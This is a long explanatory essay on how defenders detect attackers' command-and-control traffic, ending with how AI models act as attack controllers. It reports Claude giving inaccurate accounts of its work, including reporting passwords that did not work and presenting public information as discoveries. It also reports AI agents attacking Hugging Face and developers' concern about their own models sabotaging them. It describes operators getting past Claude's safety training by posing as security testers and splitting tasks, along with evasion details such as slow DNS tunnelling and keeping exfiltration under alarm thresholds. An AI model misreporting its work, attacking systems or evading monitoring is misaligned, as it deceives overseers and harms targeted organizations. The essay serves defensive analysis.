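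Blocking a callback domain stops the traffic, but defenders also want to know which machines are infected. They can find out with a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the implants' connections. The organization's DNS server returns the sinkhole's address whenever a machine looks up the malicious domain. Uninfected machines rarely have a reason to contact such a domain, so sinkhole alarms are much less affected by the base-rate problems of beacon detection.

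A registrar or court can also transfer the domain, so that victims everywhere contact the sinkhole, as happened to the main domain in the SolarWinds compromise. If malware generates its domains, defenders would have to control every name to cut off the attacker, but controlling even one well-chosen name can reveal many infected machines.

Sinkholes work only after someone has identified the domain. They also do nothing against an implant that contacts a fixed IP address without a DNS lookup.

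### Relays, cloud servers and dead drops

Attackers protect their real servers with redirectors, the relay servers that also complicate beacon detection. NSA describes a hosting provider that offered criminals "dummy" servers to forward their traffic, so that complaints and blocklistings affected those servers instead of the customers' own. The encrypted connection still has the implant's usual fingerprint, though, because it starts on the victim's machine.

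Rented cloud servers give the attacker an address in the same range as thousands of ordinary businesses. Some attackers also put their sites behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites and so hides their servers' addresses. Of the 1.36 million attacker-registered domains in Mashood and Nabeel's study, 43% used Cloudflare. The two busiest addresses in the study each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. Blocking a shared address like that could also cut off legitimate sites.

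The attacker's domain name is still visible in these cases, but using a trusted public service hides that too. The implant contacts a spreadsheet, messaging or code-hosting service that the company's own staff may use every day. The service can act as a dead drop, where one side leaves messages and the other collects them. The implant and the attacker then never connect directly, so an investigator who follows the implant's traffic reaches only the service provider, such as Google or Microsoft.

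In February 2026 Google shut down an espionage campaign that worked this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes GRIDTIDE, an implant used by a group with suspected links to China. The group had broken into 53 organizations in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and governments. Its operators typed commands into a cell of a Google spreadsheet, and GRIDTIDE read the cell, ran the command and wrote the output to other cells. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes an implant of the same name that used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for software developers, to store or relay its commands. OpenAI's own agents used dead drops in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

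### What a trusted destination leaves visible

A domain-reputation check would have allowed all of GRIDTIDE's spreadsheet traffic. The timing of the traffic was more revealing than its destination. GRIDTIDE checked a spreadsheet cell for commands every second while its operators were active. After 120 checks without a command, it began waiting a random 5 to 10 minutes between checks.

If those waits are uniformly distributed, they average 7.5 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes. Their coefficient of variation is 0.19, compared with 1 for random traffic. GRIDTIDE would check in about 192 times a day, and by the earlier rough calculation for jitter, a detector would need only about 8 intervals, or one hour, to overcome odds of 100,000 to 1. In practice, the detector would have to separate GRIDTIDE's connections from the machine's other traffic to Google by grouping connections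 by program, as Elastic's method does.

The program making the request is also a clue. People normally open Google Sheets in a browser, so Google recommends searching for other programs that use certain Sheets functions. The search needs the full web address of each request, which a network sensor can't read through encryption. It also skips any program whose file path contains the name of a common browser, so it would miss attackers who use such a name.

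GRIDTIDE also had to log in, which it did with a service account (an account meant for software) in a project that the attackers controlled. A company that can read the decrypted traffic can see that one of its servers is using an outsider's spreadsheet and investigate. Google could see the accounts directly. It disabled them, which the victims couldn't have done themselves, and this cut off the channel for every victim at once.

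Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, first detected GRIDTIDE through activity on the machine, where an unfamiliar program in a temporary folder had opened a command shell with full administrator rights. GRIDTIDE's network traffic was detectable in principle but played no part in this first detection.

### Bytes sent and received

To detect data theft, defenders first measure how much each machine normally sends. Suppose a file server sends a median of 300 megabytes a day to the internet, with a median absolute deviation of 50 megabytes. An alarm set ten deviations above the median would go off at 800 megabytes. The 77 gigabytes that the July 2025 attackers took from a file server is about 96 times that threshold.

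To stay below the threshold, the attackers could add at most 500 megabytes to a normal day's traffic. At that rate, stealing 77 gigabytes would take 154 days, but the real theft was over within about two days of the break-in. Stealing a model's weights, which can be far larger, would take longer.

Such a baseline works well for a file server that rarely sends data outside the network, but poorly for a backup server that uploads terabytes every night or a new machine with no history. If the attacker is already stealing data while the defenders measure normal traffic, the baseline will include the theft.

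Comparing how much data is sent and received helps with some of these cases. Someone who opens a web page might send 20 kilobytes and receive 2 megabytes, a ratio of sent to received data of 0.01. Uploading a large archive pushes the ratio above 1, but so do cloud backups and photo uploads, so the ratio means little until the defender knows which program sent the data and where it went.

In *Striking Back At Cobalt*, Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested how well the size and direction of traffic can reveal command-and-control activity without access to its content. They configured Cobalt Strike, an attack framework, to imitate ordinary traffic to Amazon, to a restaurant chain and to a site that distributes the jQuery code library. They then trained classifiers on standard connection records.

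Average F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1. The amount of data the victim's machine sent was among the strongest clues. Check-ins that found no command had a fixed minimum size, and returning the results of commands made the machine send much more than a shopper's browser would. Adding averages and the ratio of received to sent data improved the scores only slightly, presumably because the separate byte counts already contained most of that information.

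Parssegny and colleagues also found two flaws in their data. The malicious connections ran between virtual machines in a lab, while the harmless ones went to real websites, so their durations differed for reasons unrelated to the malware. Two network settings also differed between the Windows machines that produced the malicious traffic and the Linux machines that produced the rest. The researchers removed both clues before the main tests. On recordings of real attacks, the method reached 0.99 when the malware imitated jQuery, a disguise included in the training data, but did worse on disguises that were not included.

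### Content and staging

Reading the outgoing data would settle many doubtful cases. Data-loss-prevention software searches it for signs such as card numbers, confidentiality markings or passages from secret documents. The software can't read encrypted data, so some companies install an inspecting proxy, which decrypts each connection, examines it and re-encrypts it before sending it on.

In Sohail's test, sensors without a proxy saw addresses, ports, the start of the encrypted session, and traffic sizes and timings. Adding a proxy let them read the agents' tool calls, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths, but none of the signature detector's rules covered such calls.

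An attacker can get around the proxy's inspection by encrypting the files before sending them. The proxy can remove the outer layer of encryption but has no key for the inner one. Some programs also reject the proxy's certificate, and companies often exempt them from inspection to keep them working. In both cases, the defender can see only the size of the transfer, its destination and the program that sent it.

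Attackers often stage files before uploading them, by collecting them from several machines in one place and packing them into an archive. During staging, a workstation might suddenly receive 50 gigabytes from internal servers, run a compression program and fill most of its disk. These signs can appear hours before any data leaves the network, but only in host logs and internal traffic. An attacker who uploads straight from a file server can skip much of the staging.

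### Ten megabytes through DNS

Even networks that block most outgoing connections usually let machines look up domain names. DNS tunnelling hides data in those lookups. The attacker registers a domain and runs the server that answers queries about it. The implant encodes the data as text and places it in front of the domain. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (Ruffing, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lookup of SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ.example.com, which carries the words "Hello World". The organization's own DNS server normally forwards the query, so the infected machine doesn't have to contact the attacker's server directly. The reply can carry a command back.

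A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves about 200 for data. DNS doesn't distinguish capital from small letters, so a cautious encoder uses 32 different characters, each worth 5 bits. ("Hello World" uses a denser code that fails if any server along the way changes the capitals.)

- 200 characters × 5 bits = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes per query
- 10,000,000 bytes ÷ 125 bytes = 80,000 queries

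A 10-megabyte file therefore takes about 80,000 queries. GRIDTIDE moved files in 45-kilobyte pieces, so it could send the same file in about 220. The attacker can choose how fast to send the queries.

| Query rate | Time for 10 MB | Most queries in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 13 minutes | 80,000 |
| 10 a second | 2.2 hours | 36,000 |
| 1 a second | 22 hours | 3,600 |
| 1 a minute | 8 weeks | 60 |

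A fast DNS tunnel is conspicuous because thousands of long, different names appear under one domain. Each name must be new, or a DNS server on the way may answer from its cache and never pass the data on. Sending queries more slowly makes the hourly count look ordinary but stretches the theft over weeks. Shorter names also attract less attention, but with 20 characters of data in each instead of 200, the file takes 800,000 queries.

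The method is too slow for large thefts. Sending the 77 gigabytes from July 2025 would take 616 million queries, or nearly two years at ten a second. But a password or an encryption key fits into a single query.

Ruffing and colleagues built a detector that uses how much the names looked up under one domain vary. The names in ordinary lookups tend to resemble each other, while names that carry tunnelled data keep changing. The detector takes 20 queries to the same domain, compares every pair and gives the pattern of similarities to a random forest. The researchers trained it on about 275,000 queries from malware and tunnelling tools run in a laboratory, and about 179,000 harmless ones from a national internet provider in Serbia.

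On six further test sets, some of which contained tools new to the detector, it reached a weighted average F1 score of 0.984 and wrongly flagged 0.27% of harmless groups. A similar earlier system had a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

This method can still detect slow tunnels because it counts queries rather than elapsed time. Saitama, malware that targeted Jordan's government in 2022, pauses for about a minute between queries and rotates among three domains. Each domain still receives 20 queries in about an hour. A 10-megabyte transfer at that pace would fill 4,000 groups, provided the detector stores earlier queries for long enough.

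In a test with modified versions of known malware, the detector missed 103 of 1,460 malicious groups, mostly from two versions of the RogueRobin family. Many of the misses came from idle periods, when the implant repeatedly sent the same query to check for commands. This repetition makes the queried names look harmless, but timing analysis might detect it.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, a network that produces 100,000 harmless groups a day would still get 270 false alarms. Requiring two flagged groups in a row from the same domain would cut that to about one a day if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because content delivery networks keep generating new names and would trigger the detector repeatedly.

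The test sets were also half malicious, and some other test sets in this field are even less realistic. *DNS Tunneling* (2025) describes one with 4,000 tunnelling names and 1,000 ordinary ones. On that set, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary names would raise only ten false alarms, which hides the base-rate problem.

All of these detectors need the domain names that machines look up. If an implant sends its lookups through an encrypted web connection to a public DNS service, the organization's DNS logs won't contain them. Defenders can block known services that accept such lookups and make machines use the organization's own DNS server, or fall back on analyzing the size and timing of the encrypted traffic.

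## How much intrusion detection depends on control traffic

The argument about an AI inside its developer's network assumes that defenders catch intruders because intruders must contact an external controller. If that were generally true, defenders would discover most break-ins through C2 traffic. There seems to be no published figure for the share discovered this way, but Mandiant's yearly statistics put limits on it.

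### Who discovers intrusions

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. In the rest, they learned of the attack from an outside organization, such as the police or a security company, or from the attackers.

| Who first noticed or told the victim | All cases | Ransomware cases |
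|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organization | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. According to an article on longform.social, the median was nine days when victims discovered the break-in themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

Mandiant sorts these cases by who noticed the intrusion, not by what they noticed, so its figures give only an upper limit on how often C2 traffic provided the first evidence. Victims' own C2 monitoring provided it in at most 52% of cases. Outsiders also find victims through C2 traffic, for instance with a sinkhole, so the limit for victims and outsiders together is 86%, or 56% for ransomware. The true shares are probably much lower, because the 52% also includes intrusions noticed through antivirus alerts, odd logins and administrators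 finding an account they didn't create.

The figures leave out many of C2 detection's successes, because a company that blocks a beacon within hours has little reason to hire Mandiant. They also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably use hard-to-detect control channels more often than discovered ones do.

Remote control is still common. Of the malware families that Mandiant saw in 2025, 36% were backdoors, which let an attacker return to a machine and run commands on it, though this figure doesn't measure how many intrusions used one. But Cobalt Strike's implant, which had been the most common family for five years, fell to fourth place.

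Defenders depend most on control traffic where they have no host logs. Some newer backdoors run on equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways, which usually can't run the security software that companies install on ordinary computers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Intrusions involving one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered an average case, they would have deleted the records of its first ten months. Mandiant recommends analyzing the network traffic of these devices.

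### SolarWinds: a second phone

In 2020 a group that the security company FireEye later identified as the Russian-linked APT29 hid an implant called SUNBURST in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. SUNBURST had one of the most careful control channels that investigators have described. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how it worked in stages.

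1. SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation.
2. It then looked up a generated name under the domain avsvmcloud.com. Part of the name was an encoded form of the victim's internal domain name, so the attackers could tell from the lookup whom they had reached.
3. The DNS reply contained an address, but SUNBURST didn't connect to it. It treated the range in which the address fell as an instruction, for example to shut down permanently.
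4. If the attackers were interested in the victim, the reply named another domain, and SUNBURST contacted that one over the web.
5. The web traffic imitated Orion's own usage reports. The attackers' commands were scattered among strings of digits and letters that looked like ordinary software identifiers.

Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* lists settings for the wait between lookups that range from 30 minutes to about a month. The one-month setting varied by only an hour either way, which gives a coefficient of variation below 0.001, far more regular than any beacon with ordinary jitter. But a detector that needs four check-ins would have taken about three months to collect them.

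FireEye was itself a victim, and it found the intrusion through an account alert rather than control traffic. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the first sign came in late November 2020. An alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do that when a popular new phone comes out, and the alert initially had a severity of zero, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Someone followed it up anyway and found that the employee hadn't registered a new phone.

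More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. After using up nearly every other lead on how the attackers got in, they took apart the whole SolarWinds platform and found the implant in its updates. FireEye published its findings on 13 December. The investigators had started from a login and reached the control channel near the end of the investigation.

In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, which FireEye owned at the time, but nobody understood what they had found. This is the best evidence for C2 monitoring in the SolarWinds case, because the traffic stood out enough to start an investigation six months before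 the phone alert did, even though the experts couldn't explain it.

Palo Alto Networks' Orion server looked up the attackers' domain on 29 September. Six days later it downloaded another program, which the company's own security software running on the server blocked because of the program's behaviour.

Once FireEye had published the domain, any organization that kept DNS logs could search them for it. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy also used SUNBURST's shutdown feature as a kill switch. But Mandia warned that this didn't remove attackers who had already moved further into a network. FireEye had found that the attackers deleted their backdoors once they could log in remotely with stolen passwords. They logged in from servers they rented in the victim's country, so even the location looked normal. FireEye suggested looking for a user who seems to log in from two distant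 places within a short time, or for one machine that logs in to many others with different accounts.

### Volt Typhoon: logging in like an employee

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, works mostly with stolen passwords. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the group usually exploits a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, obtains an administrator's password, and logs in through the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted service staff use to connect remotely. It rarely uses malware after that. Its operators type commands into tools that come with Windows, which is called living off the land. In some cases they seem to have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. CISA and its partners found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least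 five years.

A beacon detector has almost nothing to measure here because the operator connects inward, at irregular times, through a service that the organization opened on purpose. Traffic from an external controller does cross the boundary, but the victim can hardly tell it from an employee's. On two servers at one victim, however, the group installed a program that opened outward connections to its own C2 servers, much like the SSH tunnel in the July 2025 intrusion.

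CISA therefore directs defenders mainly to logins and host logs. For example, certain entries in a Windows database log can show that someone has copied the file that holds an organization's passwords. In one compromise, Volt Typhoon had probably copied that file from three domain controllers over four years. Clearing a security log also creates an entry, and CISA recommends investigating every such entry.

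CISA does suggest one network technique, which uses a Zeek add-on called gait to estimate how long a message takes to get to the other side and back, separately for the basic connection and for the encrypted session inside it. Suppose a nearby relay answers the connection request in 10 milliseconds, but the encrypted replies take 180 milliseconds because they come from a machine on another continent. The difference between the two times suggests that the connection passes through a relay. CISA acknowledges that many innocent services use relays too.

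Victims often learned about Volt Typhoon from someone else. CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, the first official warning, credits private companies with identifying the activity. The Record reported that a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, found out when the FBI called. The group had been in the utility's network since February 2023, or about 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*.

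The utility was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos (2025), a company that specializes in industrial networks, and sped up the installation. The equipment confirmed that the intruders were moving between machines inside the network using Windows file sharing and remote desktop.

In October 2026 it emerged that Lumen, a telecommunications carrier on the internet's backbone, had in fact detected the group through its control traffic. Lumen had been tracking a relay network that its researchers call Silent Train. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), each session started from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hacked routers and other devices abroad, and came out through at least one in the United States, with up to six hops between operator and victim. Each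 session usually targeted one to five organizations, and the group then took the chain of relays apart.

Blocklists are of little use against such short-lived relays. Volt Typhoon could build a new chain of relays in under two minutes, and sessions lasted about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). A victim saw only the connection from the last relay, which had an American address with no history of malicious activity.

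Lumen could see links in many chains. Its researcher Michael Horka told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that his team eventually found a recurring network pattern and wrote a signature for it. The devices changed every time, but the method of connecting them evidently stayed the same. Over three years, this monitoring led to hundreds of warnings to victims, though Horka cautions that it didn't capture all of the group's activity. The chains carried break-ins and stolen data as well as commands.

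Silent Train also affects how to interpret Mandiant's figures. When an outsider reports an intrusion, control traffic may well have revealed it, even if the victim's own sensors recorded nothing unusual. Some of the 34% could therefore be C2 detections made elsewhere.

### Linwei Ding: an employee's uploads

An insider already has a password, a laptop and permission to use both. In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. According to the US indictment, he pasted the contents into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files over about a year. No outside machine directed his laptop, so there was no C2 traffic to find.

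The uploads left Google's control, and in principle Google could have noticed them. But they went to one of its own services and were probably small. If the files averaged one megabyte, Ding uploaded less than three megabytes a day, which would be hard to notice in the normal traffic of almost any office computer. The indictment says that passing the data through Notes and PDF helped him avoid immediate detection.

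Google noticed a later set of uploads, which Ding made to a second personal account in December 2023 while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a new AI company. Google searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

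So exfiltration was only part of how Google caught Ding. Google accepted a plausible excuse after the first alert, and looked again because of something it learned about his life outside the company. It already had the records of his earlier uploads but had seen no reason to examine them.

Mandiant's statistics include another group with authorized access, North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. The median time to discover them was 122 days, the same as for espionage groups and nearly nine times the overall median. Many of them work from abroad through a company laptop that an accomplice keeps in the United States, and the remote-access software they use produces traffic that resembles C2. That traffic is easy to overlook because the employer hired them and expects them to work remotely. Mandiant recommends looking for unusual behaviour by employee and contractor accounts.

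### Morris and Stuxnet: programs without an operator

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. The worm guessed passwords, exploited flaws in common network services, and entered machines that were configured to trust ones it had already infected. It didn't need commands for any of this. By a common rough estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

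People noticed the worm because it slowed their computers so much. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one, and if so, one of the two was supposed to quit. Morris apparently worried that administrators would defeat the worm by faking a positive answer, so he made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running. If other infected machines broke into a computer 70 times, it would collect about ten permanent copies. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine (the average number of programs running or waiting to run) was normally about 1 in the evening. It reached 16 a little over an hour after infection, and minutes later the machine couldn't start any new programs.

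The worm was meant to call home by sending a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after about one infection in 15, perhaps so that Morris could count infections or mislead investigators. A programming error kept it from ever sending the byte. Even if the byte had been sent, blocking it would not have affected the worm's spread.

Morris couldn't stop the worm once it got out of hand, because it had no control channel. A friend posted an anonymous message with instructions for defeating the worm, but the disrupted network delayed the message until it was of little use.

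Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, was built to work where contact with its operators was unreliable. It could travel on USB sticks into networks with no internet connection, and copies on the same local network could update each other. It carried the instructions for the sabotage, including a description of the industrial equipment to look for. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found the worm while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting.

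When Stuxnet reached the internet, it contacted two domains that posed as football sites. The security company Symantec redirected that traffic to a sinkhole and counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010. As with SUNBURST, defenders got the most use from the control channel after they had found the program by other means.

### Missing knowledge and outside decisions

These cases are famous partly because the usual alarms failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often C2 monitoring succeeds. They do show that the first premise isn't true in general. A narrower claim fits the evidence better, which is that defenders catch some outside intruders through control traffic, and that this traffic exists because those intruders need continuing direction.

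That need arises mostly because attackers lack knowledge of the target. The attackers in the July 2025 intrusion didn't know which machines held the organization's passwords until their implant ran `nltest` and sent back the output. Someone outside then had to choose the next step and send it across the boundary. Ding already knew where the valuable files were. Stuxnet's developers had learned about the plant beforehand, and Morris's worm could treat every machine much the same. Until recently, an attacker who wanted to avoid the exchange had to have an insider's knowledge or anticipate every decision when writing the program.

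Without control traffic, defenders have to rely on an intruder's access, the effects of the attack, or outgoing data. Access is a poor clue when the person is authorized, as Ding was. Effects may appear only after the damage has begun, and a worm that properly limited its own copies might have spread for much longer before anyone noticed. Outgoing data helps only if the intruder takes something, and Volt Typhoon often took little besides passwords. CISA and its partners concluded that the group mainly wanted to be in position to disrupt services during a future crisis.

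## Where the controller sits when the attacker is an AI

A language model can now make many of the decisions that a hacker used to send in from outside the network. Whether defenders can detect those decisions in transit depends on where the model runs and which machines carry out its commands. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next action | Path of a command | Who can read it |
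|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses a hosted model | Mostly the model, with a person approving key steps | From the model's provider to the hacker's machines, which attack the target | The provider and the hacker |
| Malware asks a hosted model for commands | The model, within limits the malware's author set | From the provider to the infected machine | The provider, and the victim if it decrypts the traffic |
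| A model acts through tools on its developer's computers | The model | From an inference server to a sandbox, both in the developer's network | The developer |
| A copy of a model runs on outside computers | The copy | From those computers to whatever it attacks | Whoever controls those computers |

### A hacker with a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

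The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and used MCP to connect it to ordinary hacking tools. After an operator entered a target, the framework gave Claude one small task at a time, such as scanning for services, and Claude returned a tool call. The attackers' dedicated machines ran the command against the target, and the output went back to Claude for the next decision.

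Claude's commands therefore travelled between Anthropic's servers and the attackers' own machines. Victims could not see the commands, only what the attack machines did, such as scanning, logging in with stolen passwords and querying databases. To confirm that certain exploits had worked, the framework had the target contact a server the attackers were watching, and victims could see those callbacks too.

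Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If longer runs had longer reviews, the operator was busy for 3 to 5% of the time.

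The company inferred this autonomy from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. It doesn't explain how it counted tactical work, so the 80 to 90% figure is best treated as rough.

To get past Claude's safety training, the operators said they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations. Anthropic's report doesn't mention any victim that had noticed the intrusion on its own.

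Although Anthropic could read the requests, it didn't stop the group before it launched its campaign. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so its records would not include any work the group did with another company's model.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers used stolen API keys, the secret codes a provider uses to identify which customer is making a request. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The provider could still read the requests, but they seemed to come from honest customers.

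Investigators can sometimes find another copy of the conversation on the attacker's computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected from attackers' machines running Claude Code and similar tools. A victim would normally have neither copy.

### Malware that asks a model for commands

In July 2025, Ukrainian officials received emails that appeared to come from a ministry and carried malware disguised as a PDF. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, named the malware LAMEHUG in its notice *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

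LAMEHUG contains written requests for Windows commands. One is for commands that collect information about the computer and save it in a text file, and another is for commands that copy office documents into the same folder. LAMEHUG sends these requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model available over the internet through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model returns the commands, which LAMEHUG runs without checking. It then uploads the results to a server the attackers control.

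The request to Hugging Face serves as a beacon, since the malware calls out and the reply contains a command. But the replying server belongs to a legitimate company with a good reputation. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers' own control servers were also on hijacked legitimate systems, so a reputation check might have passed those too. The upload was still ordinary exfiltration and left the usual clues.

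LAMEHUG's model is hardly a controller. It gets the same requests from every machine and never receives the output of the commands it writes, so it can't adapt to what the malware finds. A fixed script could have collected much the same files. The main benefit to the attackers is that the malware doesn't contain the commands, so antivirus software can't recognize them there.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, as the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. It also describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that requests code from Google's Gemini model to help it evade antivirus software. One version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program. This would give a timing detector 24 check-ins a day, which is more than enough if the interval is regular.

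An implant called CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos made public in September 2026, leaves more decisions to AI models. It prompts four commercial models to choose its next step from a short menu that includes stealing passwords, injecting code into another program and making itself permanent. The implant takes the step with the most votes, and DeepSeek's vote breaks a tie. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a C2 server run by the attacker.

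CLOSEDQUORUM still produces outgoing traffic. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that it sends the models' decisions and the stolen data to the attacker through Discord, a chat service. An infected machine would therefore contact five outside services. The copy that Talos found had placeholders instead of the API keys and Discord address, so nobody has watched it complete an attack.

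These programs depend on someone else's service, and the provider can cut them off. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* reports that LAMEHUG samples contained 284 different Hugging Face keys, which would help the malware keep working if the platform cancelled some of them. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with places to tap or swipe. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the backdoor's operators can send it new Gemini keys over a conventional C2 channel, so it too can keep working if a key is cancelled.

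A victim that doesn't decrypt its traffic sees only an encrypted connection to an AI company, and can't tell whether a model is involved. For example, the SesameOp implant used OpenAI's Assistants API as a dead drop, without using a model. Microsoft found that the implant's commands and results were encrypted, so OpenAI stored the messages but couldn't read the commands the way it could read a prompt.

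Defenders can check which program is making the connection. Microsoft's suggested search lists every program that contacts OpenAI's API, and Talos recommends looking for an unfamiliar Windows program that sends similar requests to several models within a short time. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that Google describes, gets around such checks by using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so the request to the model comes from a program the victim chose to run.

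Searching files for API keys runs into the base-rate problem again. SentinelOne searched a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 that contained keys for AI services, but almost all of those files were harmless. It had more success searching for prompts, because a prompt often shows what the program is for.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) argues that several kinds of AI-driven malware must submit stolen documents to an outside model for analysis. A hidden marker in a document could then alert the model's provider. This wouldn't catch LAMEHUG, which uses the model to generate commands and sends the documents straight to the attackers. It would work better against malware that relies on a model to assess what it has found.

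### A model on its developer's own computers

Suppose an AI developer runs an agent to fix a software bug. The model outputs an instruction to open a file, and the next request to the model includes the file's contents. If the agent starts looking for passwords instead, the exchange works the same way.

Inference traffic therefore serves as the C2 channel. The model replaces the attacker's server, and the orchestration layer and sandbox replace the implant. The orchestration layer contacts the model, as an implant contacts its server, and receives the command in the reply. But both ends belong to the developer, and every legitimate agent routinely produces the same kind of traffic.

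Timing statistics have little to work with here. The earlier calculation for beacons asked how much more likely each interval was to come from a beacon than from random traffic. For agents the comparison is

likelihood ratio = P(interval | agent is misbehaving) ÷ P(interval | agent is doing its job)

If legitimate and malicious work produce the same pattern of intervals, the likelihood ratio is 1, and collecting more data doesn't change the odds that an agent is malicious. Anthropic could tell from the speed of the espionage group's attack that it was automated, but speed wouldn't distinguish a misbehaving agent from thousands of other automated ones. The traffic's destination wouldn't either, because every agent has to contact an inference server.

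The content differs because the developer can log each prompt, tool call and result as readable text, and can even check a command before the sandbox runs it. A company watching encrypted C2 traffic rarely has such a complete record. Biasini, interviewed in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, advises organizations to capture their agents' prompts and responses so they can later reconstruct what happened.

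A person or program still has to recognize the harm in the text. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace says in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* that each of an agent's actions may look acceptable even when the whole chain is harmful. The espionage group exploited this by giving Claude its attack in small pieces. Unlike Claude in that case, a developer can read the whole chain, provided its logs connect the work of agents that share a task.

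The model's account of its work is less reliable than the commands and their output. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A reviewer who read only its summaries would have been misled about the attack, even though Claude apparently wasn't trying to hide anything from the operators.

Developers consider attacks by their own models possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage by the company's models as a separate threat. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the company rates the risk from harmful actions that models take largely on their own as low but not negligible.

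### A copy on outside computers

If a copy of a model runs on computers outside its developer's control, the developer no longer receives its prompts and tool calls. The exchange between the copy and its tools stays on those computers, and whoever controls them decides whether to record it. When the copy attacks another organization, its commands cross that organization's boundary just as a human hacker's would.

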